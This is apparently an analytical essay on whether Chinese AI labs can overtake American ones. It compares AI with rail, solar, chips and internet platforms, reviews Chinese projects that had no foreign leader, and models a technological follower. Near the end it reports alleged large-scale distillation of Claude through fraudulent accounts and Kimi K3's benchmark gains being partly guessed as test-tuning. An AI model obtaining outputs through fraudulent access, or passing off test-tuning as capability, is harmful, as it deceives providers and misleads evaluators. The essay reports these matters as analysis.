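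Forecasters have also underestimated Chinese labs, and people in the industry disagree even about how large the gap was in the past. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and only two to three months behind afterwards. Epoch's figures show a gap ranging from four to 14 months, so Zhang's account greatly exaggerates the change.

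State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. Chinese models have come close in some rankings. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and GLM-5.2 topped a coding ranking in June 2026. State of AI considers it an open question whether a Chinese model can take and hold first place on a major leaderboard long enough to change how the market sees Chinese AI.

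## Which earlier industry does AI most resemble?

Unlike the eight industries in the previous section, AI is both fairly easy to learn and subject to strict foreign controls. Chinese labs can learn how to build a language model from published papers and downloadable models, but they can't freely buy the best chips for training it.

### Scoring AI

The table compares AI with six earlier industries on seven factors that speed or slow catch-up. "Helps" means conditions favoured Chinese firms, and "hinders" means conditions held them back. The entries are judgements.

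| Cause | AI | Rail | Solar | Electric vehicles | Telecoms | Internet platforms | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or copying | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Helps | Mixed |
| Tacit knowledge | Mixed | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Hinders |
| Speed of the frontier | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Hinders |
| Access to capital | Hinders | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Helps |
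| State-backed demand | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Helps |
| Strength of incumbents | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Helps | Hinders | Mixed | Hinders |
| Access to inputs | Hinders | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Hinders |

AI is easy to copy because labs can study open-weight models and distil closed ones. Tacit knowledge is a partial barrier. Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs have world-class talent, but researchers gain much of their know-how by running experiments, and a lab short of compute can run fewer. The frontier moves fast, though Chinese labs have so far kept pace.

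The biggest difference between AI and the earlier industries is capital. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium Group study, reports that American firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. AI's incumbents are also strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are leading the new technology themselves, whereas many carmakers dismissed electric cars.

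State-backed demand helps China, as it did in trains and electric cars. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70% AI penetration in six areas of the economy and society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local governments also subsidise supply, typically paying 30–60% of what a company spends on renting compute to train models, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Beijing's city government repays 40% if the hardware is Chinese and 30% if it is foreign.

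In the table, AI matches rail on four of the seven causes, solar, telecoms and chips on three each, and electric vehicles and internet platforms on one each. But this count weights the causes equally, and changing one or two debatable entries would change the order. The two causes on which AI stands out are more informative. Only chips share its controlled inputs, and Chinese firms in the other industries never faced rivals with so much more money than they had. Which precedent someone chooses therefore depends mainly on which cause they think will decide the outcome.

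### Scale and power, as in solar panels and electric cars

People who expect China to overtake the United States in AI usually cite its manufacturing successes. Domino Theory's *The case for China beating the U.S. on AI* used solar panels as its example. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, pointed to electric vehicles. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he said the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years, but that scale alone would not be enough.

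The best evidence for their view is China's electricity supply. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than the United States and its allies combined. Much of it could come from coal plants that now run less than half the time, while American developers wait for permits and grid connections. But Huawei's main AI system uses 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, so 280 gigawatts would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia's system. That would still be enough to match American computing power.

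But spare electricity is useful only if China has chips to run on it. Chinese solar companies could buy production lines from many toolmakers, and each panel they made gave them experience that cut the cost of the next. AI labs can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so making more copies teaches them little. A model's quality depends mainly on the research and compute used to develop it. If the scale of investment determines which country leads, as the solar precedent suggests, the United States currently has the advantage.

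Chip scarcity also weakens Zhang's argument that overcapacity is an advantage. Building solar factories in every province produced a glut of cheap panels, but doing the same with data centres may only spread scarce chips more thinly. Guizhou, a poor province that has become a computing hub, has more than fifty data centres. American Affairs estimates that their combined AI computing power is about a quarter of what the American company xAI has at one site in Memphis. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

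### Compute, as in chips

Anthropic makes the fullest case that AI will follow the pattern of chips. In a May 2026 paper, it argues that talent, data and better algorithms count for little without enough compute, and that compute itself produces better algorithms because a lab with more chips can test more ideas. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models.

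Anthropic would benefit from such policies because it competes with Chinese labs. But some of those labs also see compute as the bottleneck. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all come from the gap in compute. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions. A founder talking to investors has reasons to blame a chip shortage, but the shortage is well documented.

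The main difficulty for the chip comparison is that American spending on data centres rose from five times China's to ten times, yet Chinese models did not fall further behind. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much compute should give a lead of one to two years, but the measured lag averages about seven months.

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs get round the controls by smuggling chips, distilling American models and renting computing power abroad. It cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because the rules cover selling a chip but not using it remotely. Chan accepts that distillation is a serious problem but says that it can improve a model only so much and that Chinese labs have also made real innovations.

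A technique from the Chinese lab Moonshot reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient. To make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, a lab would need more than ten independent improvements of that size, since ten would multiply its efficiency by only about 9.3. American labs would also have to do without them, which is unlikely because Moonshot published its method. Chinese ingenuity can therefore partly explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is small, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Goujon and colleagues think that without better records of who is using American chips and models, nobody can tell how much Chinese progress depends on them.

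AI is easier to catch up in than chipmaking because Chinese labs can get around the controls by renting chips over the internet and learning from other models' answers. SMIC can't get the use of an extreme-ultraviolet machine or learn to make a chip in these ways. How closely AI resembles chipmaking therefore depends on American policy. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large chip sales.

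### Products and use, as in internet platforms

Chinese internet companies succeeded without inventing the technology beneath their products. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks China's "fast follow" plan for AI is similar. It has three parts:

- China works to catch up in chip production, which it expects to take about ten years.
- Until then, it accepts weaker models but uses smuggled chips and American advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.
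- It puts these models to work in factories, robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States does.

Alexander is confident in the last step partly because of China's record of building solar power and high-speed rail. A slightly worse model that runs factories could be worth more than a better one that only answers questions. He says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing have decided.

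Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon that this account relies too heavily on the idea that Chinese leaders don't believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Liang Wenfeng has said that he believes in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Krishnan also thinks China's achievements in electric vehicles, solar panels and 5G went beyond following, or at least can't be distinguished from innovation. He calls any current scepticism in Beijing an "unstable parameter" because the Communist Party can redirect money quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity.

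Later evidence supports Krishnan's view of the companies' aims. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) have said that AGI is their goal, and Zhipu's founder repeated it to his staff in July 2026. The government's position is less clear. According to American Affairs, it has not settled on one approach, while RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that discussion in Beijing centres on economic and industrial uses. Krishnan is also doubtful about Chinese applications. He finds that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are worse products than their underlying models would suggest, which is a problem for a plan that depends on applications.

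Other writers share Alexander's emphasis on use. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong describes China's path as going from 1 to 10 rather than from 0 to 1, according to Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China could become much more productive by using AI in its leading industries, even if its models and hardware lag, and that early gains could help it improve both. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models and that Chinese carmakers already put AI assistants in their vehicles.

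The political scientist Jeffrey Ding agrees that use matters most but doubts that China is good at it. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding 2024) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads to many industries, and needs further inventions in those industries before it raises productivity. Electricity, for example, did so only after companies had reorganised their factories around it. Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading such technologies than from inventing them. In his account, the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 mainly because it used machine tools across almost all its industries, and much less because it led in new fields such as chemicals.

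*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) measures China's ability to spread technology by separating the indicators in a world innovation ranking that concern producing innovations from those that concern spreading them. China's average rank was 13.8 for producing innovations, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading them, against 26.9 for the United States. Chinese firms were also slow to adopt cloud computing, an important channel for spreading AI. In 2018, over 85% of American firms used it, more than double the Chinese rate. Ding regards high-speed rail and mobile payments, the successes people usually cite, as exceptions.

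Ding's evidence is a useful check on Alexander, who infers from a few famous successes that China is good at putting technology to use. But Ding's figures date from 2020 or earlier, before AI Plus and cheap Chinese models. His argument also concerns long-run economic growth, and he told the Senate that it applies less to military power, which matters a great deal in Alexander's account.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, compared with 31% for American models. But downloads bring in little money, and companies can switch models far more easily than people can leave a social network their friends use. Yao thinks having the best model matters less in consumer products but is essential in business software, where better answers mean higher profits. American companies also dominate the software through which many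 businesses will use AI.

### Why there may be no precedent

Unlike solar panels, AI systems may be able to help build their successors. Goujon and colleagues report that the leading labs have begun to use their models this way. If that help becomes substantial, a lead that would have seemed unimportant in earlier industries could be decisive in AI.

In a hypothetical example, a lab's first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. Each generation doubles the speed of research, so the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A follower starts 6 months after the leader and works just as fast.

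| Months since the leader started | Generations finished by the leader | Generations finished by the follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The follower is always six months behind, but the leader can do more and more in six months. If the leader also has more chips, the lag in months could grow too, which extends Anthropic's argument about compute and algorithms. Alexander sees this as the weak point of the fast-follow plan, because a Chinese advantage in robots and drones would look much less impressive next to an American superintelligence.

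The example assumes that research keeps doubling in speed, which it may not, because AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If progress slowed after the fourth generation, the follower would catch up six months later. Followers may also benefit from the leader's AI, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their research. Krishnan gives little weight to self-improvement without human help and doubts that a breakthrough would stay secret for years. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions Washington's assumption that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage.

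Public tests don't yet show a small lead compounding. The gap between Chinese and American models has had no clear trend since early 2025, although American labs may be further ahead with models they use only internally. For now, the possibility that a lead could compound is a reason to trust every precedent less as AI takes over more of the research, but it isn't evidence that the United States has already won.

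### How the forecast changes

Chinese labs entered the field of large language models in 2021. Adding the time that each earlier industry took to reach a technical lead gives very different dates:

| Precedent | Chinese technical lead in AI | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 2035 | Scale, power and engineering |
| Solar panels | 2041 | Scale, power and engineering |
| Internet platforms | 2040, in some products only | Products and use |
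| Chips | No date | Compute |
| None | No date | How much AI speeds up AI research |

Rail, which matched AI on the most causes, gives a date of 2034. None of these dates is a serious forecast, because software improves faster than factories do. Chinese labs came within months of the frontier in about four years, and Yao's three to five years would be much quicker than any of the precedents. The table is more useful for showing that the answer ranges from about a decade to possibly never, depending on the precedent.

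The precedents are easier to reconcile if following and overtaking have different causes. Chinese labs follow quickly because they can access foreign knowledge, as China's train makers did. To overtake, they would have to run more of the expensive experiments themselves, and the chip shortage should matter most there. This points to an outcome close to RAND's forecast that China will probably remain "at least a close second place" behind the United States. RAND expects state support for research, talent and compute to speed up Chinese progress, but thinks limited compute forces companies to choose between improving their models now and protecting themselves against future sanctions.

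A close second place would not be very stable for China, because it depends on the chip shortage lasting. Goujon and colleagues score China against the United States and its allies on each part of the AI industry, out of 4 and mostly from market shares. China now scores 0.6 in chips, against 3.2 for the other side, while the two are level at 2.7 in models, where the score counts adoption as well as performance. In their worst 2035 scenario for the United States, China's chip score triples to 1.8 and it leads in models by 3.1 to 2.7. In their best, China's chip score stays at 0.6 and it trails in models by 1.8 to 3.4. China takes the lead in models only in the scenario in which its chip industry improves, though the 2035 scores are assumptions, and Goujon and colleagues favour an American-led coalition against China.

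## Has China advanced technologies that no foreign country led?

Chinese companies could learn from foreign trains, solar cells and telephone exchanges, just as Chinese AI labs can learn from American models. These cases therefore can't show how China performs when it has no foreign technology to learn from.

Chinese engineers have worked without a foreign leader to follow in several situations. Some, such as the makers of trains, solar cells and batteries, passed the leader and kept improving the same technology. Others lost their foreign teachers halfway through. A few attempted something that nobody had shown to be possible, and only these attempts fully test the independence prediction.

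### Power lines above a million volts

Mountains and long distances separate China's big cities from much of its coal, water, wind and sunshine. Sending electricity that far wastes a lot of it as heat, and the remedy is a higher voltage:

power lost = (power sent)² × resistance ÷ voltage²

Raising the voltage on a given wire from 500 to 1,100 kilovolts (kV) cuts the power loss to about a fifth, so a line that lost 20% of its power would lose about 4%.

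China began by buying high-voltage transmission technology from abroad. A 500 kV line that opened in 1989 to carry hydroelectric power to Shanghai used equipment from the European company ABB. In 2004 Liu Zhenya took over State Grid, the state-owned company that runs the network in nearly 90% of the country, and began lobbying for much higher voltages. According to Scenario Journal's *China's Giant Transmission Grid Could Be The Key To Cutting Climate Emissions* (2019), State Grid at first worked closely with ABB and Siemens, then developed its own transformers and control software. It switched on its first million-volt line in 2009. By the end of 2017, China had 21 ultra-high-voltage lines and had spent at least 400 billion yuan ($57 billion) on them. State Grid was also building a 1,100 kV line from Xinjiang to eastern China that would carry 50% more electricity 600 miles further than any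 earlier line.

State Grid's million-volt line had a Soviet predecessor in Kazakhstan. That 432-kilometre line, begun in 1980, ran commercially at 1,150 kV and now runs at 500 kV, according to Wikipedia's *Ekibastuz–Kokshetau high-voltage line*. Both lines used alternating current, so Chinese engineers knew that such a voltage could work.

China worked with foreign companies to reach its highest direct-current voltages, which suit the longest distances and had no foreign precedent. Siemens won the contract to supply the world's first 800 kV direct-current line, which opened in southern China in 2010. ABB and State Grid jointly developed the transformer for the 1,100 kV line, and ABB says it has developed all the other major equipment such a line needs. So although China leads in building and running these lines, foreign suppliers have kept up with the technology.

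Other countries may have had less use for these transmission lines. In a 2018 MIT Technology Review article, later republished by Scenario Journal, an American energy researcher said that only the Chinese were seriously building them. Critics in China thought the lines expensive and risky, and suspected State Grid of wanting to strengthen its hold on the market. As in high-speed rail, a single state-owned buyer could commit to a technology on a scale that a divided industry would not have attempted.

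### DJI's drones

The drone maker DJI began with no state plan behind it and no dominant foreign company to imitate. Frank Wang, a student in Hong Kong, founded it with classmates in 2006 to sell a drone helicopter he had built for a university project. InvestHK's *Seeing the Unseen* (2015) reports that DJI launched its first important flight controller, the electronics that keep a drone steady, in 2009. The market began growing rapidly in 2013 with DJI's Phantom 2 Vision.

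Research laboratories had already shown that small drones could fly well. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*, they had posted videos of quadcopters (drones with four rotors) performing agile manoeuvres. Wang switched from helicopters to quadcopters when he saw the demand for aerial photography. According to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *DJI*, the company concentrated from 2012 on steady flight, camera mounts that cancel out shaking, and live video.

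The French company Parrot and the American start-up 3D Robotics were also selling drones, and the camera maker GoPro began selling them later. The South China Morning Post reports that 3D Robotics and GoPro stopped making drones. By 2020 DJI had almost 77% of the American consumer market, and no competitor had more than 4%.

DJI is good evidence that a Chinese company can lead a new kind of product from the start, in a market open to American competitors. Wang reached a mass market seven years after founding the company. But he combined abilities that laboratories and other companies had already demonstrated, much as WeChat's developers did.

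### The bomb after the Soviet advisers left

China's nuclear weapons programme shows what happened when foreign help stopped. The programme began in January 1955, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a model atomic bomb and its technical data. In June 1959 Soviet leaders wrote that they would not send the model for the time being. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) attributes this decision mainly to China's shelling of an island off Taiwan in 1958, which Beijing had not discussed with Moscow.

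The last Soviet nuclear specialists left by 23 August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the 30 industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised were complete, and nine others had to close for lack of equipment and materials. Even so, China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

Historians disagree about how much credit the Soviet Union deserves for China's bomb. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested one in 1964 without Soviet aid. By the end of 1959, Moscow had sent 233 experts to help set up the nuclear industry, and some 260 Chinese had received training in nuclear engineering. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that foreign aid hindered China in the longer term, and rejects Soviet claims to have saved it at least 15 years. Shen and Xia make the stronger case about the date, because China had almost no nuclear industry in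 1955 and would have needed much longer to build one alone. But their evidence also shows that Moscow withheld important parts of the uranium enrichment technology, so Chinese engineers had to solve some of the hardest problems themselves.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test, because China had no working foreign design. A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, and this releases far more energy. A small theory group began work on China's hydrogen bomb in December 1960. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), the designers first studied a Soviet model that wrapped layers of fusion fuel around an atomic bomb, but concluded after about a year that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. Their simulations of another approach showed that it would consume more energy than it produced.

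The designers also looked for clues in foreign publications. They borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945, but all they found was one sentence crediting the American physicist Edward Teller with a "brilliant idea". Photographs in foreign magazines were more useful. Many nuclear missiles looked like long cylinders, whereas the layered design would have produced a large sphere, so one scientist inferred that a hydrogen bomb worked on a different principle.

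China tested that principle on 28 December 1966 and exploded a full hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, a year ahead of its official target. It went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen device in 26 months, faster than any of the other four early nuclear powers, while the United States took more than seven years. Zhang relies partly on Chinese memoirs and blogs, whose writers may play down foreign help, but the test dates are not in dispute.

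The designers also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they started. Suppose a team can think of five designs, needs a year to test each, and gives the whole idea a 30% chance of being possible. If it is possible, exactly one of the five works. After four failures, the chance that the last design works is

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

A sensible government might well stop there. A team that knows someone else has succeeded would be certain that the fifth design works, and would carry on. The foreign tests gave the Chinese designers no blueprint, but they did give them a good reason to persist after each failure.

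### Entangled light from a satellite

Satellite quantum communication comes closest to being a field that China opened. It uses pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties remain correlated however far apart they are. Two people can use these photons to agree on a secret key for their messages, and they can detect an eavesdropper because eavesdropping disturbs the photons.

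Optical fibre absorbs too many photons to do this over long distances. At a typical loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre, the chance of a photon pair surviving a combined 1,200 kilometres of fibre is

10^(−0.2 × 1,200 ÷ 10) = 10^(−24)

A source producing ten million photon pairs a second would deliver one pair through such fibre about every three billion years. Most of the path from a satellite runs through empty space, where hardly anything absorbs the light. *Micius quantum experiments in space* (2022), a review of the Chinese satellite's results, puts the satellite's advantage over such fibre at 17 orders of magnitude, which would cut the wait for each pair to about a second.

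China launched Micius, a quantum communications satellite, in 2016. It sent entangled photons to ground stations 1,200 kilometres apart and exchanged secret keys with stations in China and Austria. *Satellite-Based Entanglement Distribution Over 1200 kilometers* (2017), which reported the entanglement result, lists only Chinese institutions. By 2021 China had linked the satellite to a ground network between Beijing and Shanghai, spanning a total of 4,600 kilometres, according to *Advances in Space Quantum Communications* (2021). *QEYSSat 2.0* (2023), a Canadian white paper, calls Micius the first major satellite of its kind and says that China now leads the field.

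The idea came from outside China, though. An American and a Canadian researcher published the first method for sharing quantum keys in 1984. *Space-QUEST* (Ursin, Jennewein and colleagues, 2008) proposed testing quantum communication from the International Space Station, after several years of studies supported by the European Space Agency. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger, who co-wrote the paper, had supervised the doctorate of Pan Jianwei, the leader of the Micius project.

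Chinese scientists were the first to show that the idea worked over such distances, and they did so while the European project was still only a proposal. A Japanese team also sent quantum signals to the ground from a satellite weighing about 50 kilograms, compared with 631 for Micius, so China was ahead but not alone. Micius shows that China will pay for an expensive first attempt when the physics looks sound, but not that it would have developed the physics by itself.

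### A reactor that others gave up

The pebble-bed reactor has a similar history, except that other countries had already built small ones. Its fuel is in hundreds of thousands of balls about the size of billiard balls, and helium carries away the heat. The design should prevent a meltdown because the nuclear reaction slows as the fuel heats up. Tsinghua University opened a small test reactor in 2000 and used it for safety tests, including one in which all forced cooling was lost.

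The full-sized plant, in Shandong province, has two reactors driving one turbine. Workers poured the first concrete in December 2012, and the plant began commercial operation in December 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Chinese HTR-PM Demo begins commercial operation*. It is the world's first modular plant of its type and uses more than 2,200 sets of equipment that nobody had built before. World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* reports that each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat, 80% of its designed output.

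Germany ran pebble-bed reactors from the 1960s until it closed the last one in 1989. German engineers also drew up the modular concept. The Shandong plant was the first to put that concept into practice (Hackaday, 2023). South Africa later led the field. According to Engineering News' *A pebble bed modular reactor nuclear power plant reaches full power*, South Africa's reactor company signed a cooperation agreement with Chinese organisations in March 2009, and the country effectively ended its programme the same year.

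China therefore became the leader partly because other countries stopped working on the technology. Its advantage was more than 30 years of continuous research, which few private companies would have paid for. Chinese engineers still had to solve many practical problems without a working plant to inspect, but they were finishing a design that foreign engineers had begun.

### From 0 to 1, or from 1 to 10

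Chinese scholars describe inventing something new as going "from 0 to 1", and improving and spreading it as going "from 1 to 10". Huang Ping thinks China is better at going from 1 to 10. He surveyed research institutes and companies in southern and eastern China and, according to Sinification, found that they rated the country's technology much lower than the public did. The political scientist Zheng Yongnian places most Chinese industry at "4 to 7", while more confident commentators say it has reached "8 to 10".

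The scholars also disagree about the cause. Huang follows the philosopher Wu Guosheng, who argues that Chinese tradition values learning for its practical use rather than for its own sake. The economists Justin Yifu Lin and Huang Yasheng think the old civil service examinations held back potential innovators. Matthews argues that copying was more efficient while China was behind, and he rejects the idea that Chinese culture or communism prevents innovation.

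If culture is the obstacle, original work should remain scarce for a long time, but if copying was a sensible choice for a latecomer, original work should increase as China approaches the frontier. ASPI's counts of highly cited papers, in which China has gone from leading a few technologies to leading most of them, fit Matthews's explanation better. The counts aren't conclusive, since a paper can be widely cited for improving somebody else's idea. Matthews also cites a record that a Chinese fusion reactor set in January 2025, but that reactor is a tokamak, a type invented in the Soviet Union.

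Huang Ping argues, unusually, that China should not spend too much on basic research. He says that applied projects have received large sums under the label of basic research and have often produced little but papers. If he is right, more money won't help until universities and agencies reward something other than papers. He adds that foreign governments can block technologies but not scientific knowledge, so China can let others make the discoveries. This is reasonable advice for a follower, but it assumes that researchers abroad will keep making and publishing discoveries.

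The evidence on political control is mixed. The hydrogen bomb designers needed special permission from their ministry to read foreign newspapers, and the Cultural Revolution set Chinese chipmaking back by a decade. But during the Cultural Revolution, China also tested its first hydrogen bomb and discovered artemisinin, a malaria drug that Chinese researchers isolated in 1972, five years after the government began a secret search for one. Artemisinin is probably the best example of China creating something new, since the researchers found it through a traditional remedy and not a foreign drug. In both projects the state wanted a specific result and protected the people working on it. Control may do more harm to research whose use officials can't foresee, but none of these cases tests that.

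### How fast China moves without a leader

The table gives the time from the start of each Chinese project to its first clear success.

| Technology | What others had already done | Chinese project | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-volt power line | Built one in the Soviet Union | 2004–2009 | 5 |
| Consumer drones | Flown quadcopters in laboratories | 2006–2013 | 7 |
| Atomic bomb | Built bombs and trained Chinese engineers | 1955–1964 | Nearly 10 |
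| Hydrogen bomb | Built bombs but kept the design secret | 1960–1967 | 6.5 |
| Quantum satellite | Worked out the theory and tested it on the ground | 2011–2017 | 6 |
| Pebble-bed power plant | Run smaller reactors and designed a modular one | Before 1991–2023 | Over 30 |

Five of the six projects took ten years or less, so Chinese engineers don't necessarily slow down when they have no product to copy. The hydrogen bomb and the satellite each took less time than China's solar industry needed to reach the technical frontier. But a first success is easier to achieve than a lead over competitors who are still improving, and governments gave the bomb and the satellite a priority that few industries get.

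The pebble-bed reactor took longest even though others had shown that the basic idea worked, so a foreign example does not guarantee speed. Speed also depends on urgency and on how long things take to build. China wanted the hydrogen bomb as soon as possible, but the reactor was less urgent because China had many other ways to generate electricity.

These projects are also well known because they succeeded. In 1964, the year of the first atomic test, China began a missile defence programme called Project 640 and hoped to have a complete system by the mid-1970s. The technology was too difficult, and the project had to compete with other programmes for scarce money. The government ended it in 1982 without a working system.

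## How would Chinese AI have progressed without the US safety-motivated labs?

Chinese AI labs have had an American language model ahead of them ever since they entered the field in 2021. How they would have done without one is therefore a question about a world that never existed, and people who answer it often have different worlds in mind. There are at least three:

- **No US frontier.** No American company builds large language models, so Chinese labs have nobody to follow.
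- **A later frontier.** OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind never exist, but other American firms build similar systems some time afterwards.
- **A less open frontier.** American labs advance as fast as they did, but they publish less and make their models harder to copy.

Taken strictly, the independence prediction is about a world with no US frontier. Critics of the safety-motivated labs mostly need to consider only a world where that frontier arrived later, because the rest of the American industry would still exist without those three companies.

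Any answer also needs a timeframe. When DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether China would build AGI if Western labs stopped, one person replied that China very likely couldn't do it in a year and probably could in a century. Even if China would eventually have built AGI without Western labs, the world could have gone decades without it.

### A model of a follower

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country behind the frontier improves faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. Later versions of their model add what the follower achieves by itself:

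follower's yearly progress = g + c × (frontier − follower)

Here g is the progress the follower would make with nobody to copy, and c is how fast it copies. If c is 3, each point of the gap adds 3 points to the follower's yearly progress.

Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier rises 15 points a year and Chinese labs stay 5 points behind, which is four months of progress. To keep the gap constant, they must also gain 15 points a year. A pure copier, which makes no progress of its own (g = 0) and gains 3 points a year for each point of the gap (c = 3), gains 0 + 3 × 5 = 15. An innovator with g = 12 and c = 0.6 gains 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 15. Since both stay 5 points behind, nobody could tell them apart by measuring the gap.

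If the frontier slows to 7.5 points a year, the copier's gap shrinks to 2.5 points, where copying also brings in 7.5 points a year. Its lag briefly rises to about five months, then returns to four, because 2.5 points is four months of progress at the frontier's new speed. The innovator still gains 12 points a year from its own work, so it closes its gap in about ten months and takes the lead.

| What changes | Copier (g = 0, c = 3) | Innovator (g = 12, c = 0.6) |
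|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays 4 months behind | Stays 4 months behind |
| Frontier slows to half speed | Stays about 4 months behind | Takes the lead after 10 months |
| Frontier stops | Almost catches up, then stops too | Takes the lead after 4 to 5 months |
| Copying becomes half as fast | Falls 8 months behind | Falls 8 months behind, but more slowly |

We therefore can't tell how dependent China is from the gap between Chinese and American models. The lag has had no clear trend since early 2025, which is equally consistent with China copying and with China innovating.

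In *America First*, mtslive points out that two popular beliefs conflict. One is that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down, and the other is that Chinese labs advance by borrowing from American models. If Chinese labs do rely on borrowing, the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty, but if they innovate on their own, an American slowdown would give them the lead.

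The model crudely treats g as fixed, though a government or company may spend more on its own research after seeing what someone else has achieved. But it does show that we should look for evidence about g.

### Gwern and the case for dependence

Gwern made the best-known argument for a low g in November 2024, in the thread that Larks reposted. Drawing on Steve Hsu, an American physicist with many contacts in China, he argued that Chinese science rewards incremental, easily cited work and discourages bold research, but produces superb follow-up research once the government sets a clear target. He said nobody in China wanted to risk a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit backing from the top. In his view, China could afford to wait for the Americans to prove what was possible and then do it more cheaply, as BYD did after Tesla.

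An American victory would then create competitors. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern argues that the first country to reach AGI shows everyone else that it can be done, and increasingly how, so its rivals would follow within a year or two. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no real rival programme, and which ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too.

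Hsu, Gwern's main source, rejects the claim that China wasn't interested. He replied that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier in AI, and that the careerism he had described exists in the West too. In the podcast Gwern was summarising, Hsu had also mentioned national plans for data centres and domestic chips.

But Hsu was describing China two years after ChatGPT. His correction doesn't show that anyone there would have paid for a huge training run before OpenAI demonstrated the results, and Gwern's point about the billion dollars is most persuasive for that earlier period.

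In 2023, more people agreed that China depended on American work. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and still relied largely on American research and technology. They concluded that regulating American AI would not let China surge ahead. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Helen Toner worked, summarised their view as being that fears that it would were "overblown". Their assessment of the gap is now out of date, since Chinese labs closed much of it over the following two years. They also described what Chinese labs were using, which doesn't establish what those labs could have managed without American work.

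The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Beijing has deliberately chosen to be a fast follower. He thinks switching to leading would be so difficult and expensive that it would take a while even if the United States paused completely. He says he has no inside information.

### What distillation can and can't show

The most direct evidence of dependence is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

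Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. But one tester found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Although text copied from the web could also cause this, the test result and Anthropic's records together make some distillation very likely.

Anthropic's figures show how much the labs tried to copy, and they come from a competitor. They don't show how much better the models became. Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, made a rough guess at this for K3, which thezvi reproduces:

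| Source of K3's unusually large benchmark gains | Leech's guess |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model to the tests | 25% |
| Tuning it to common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
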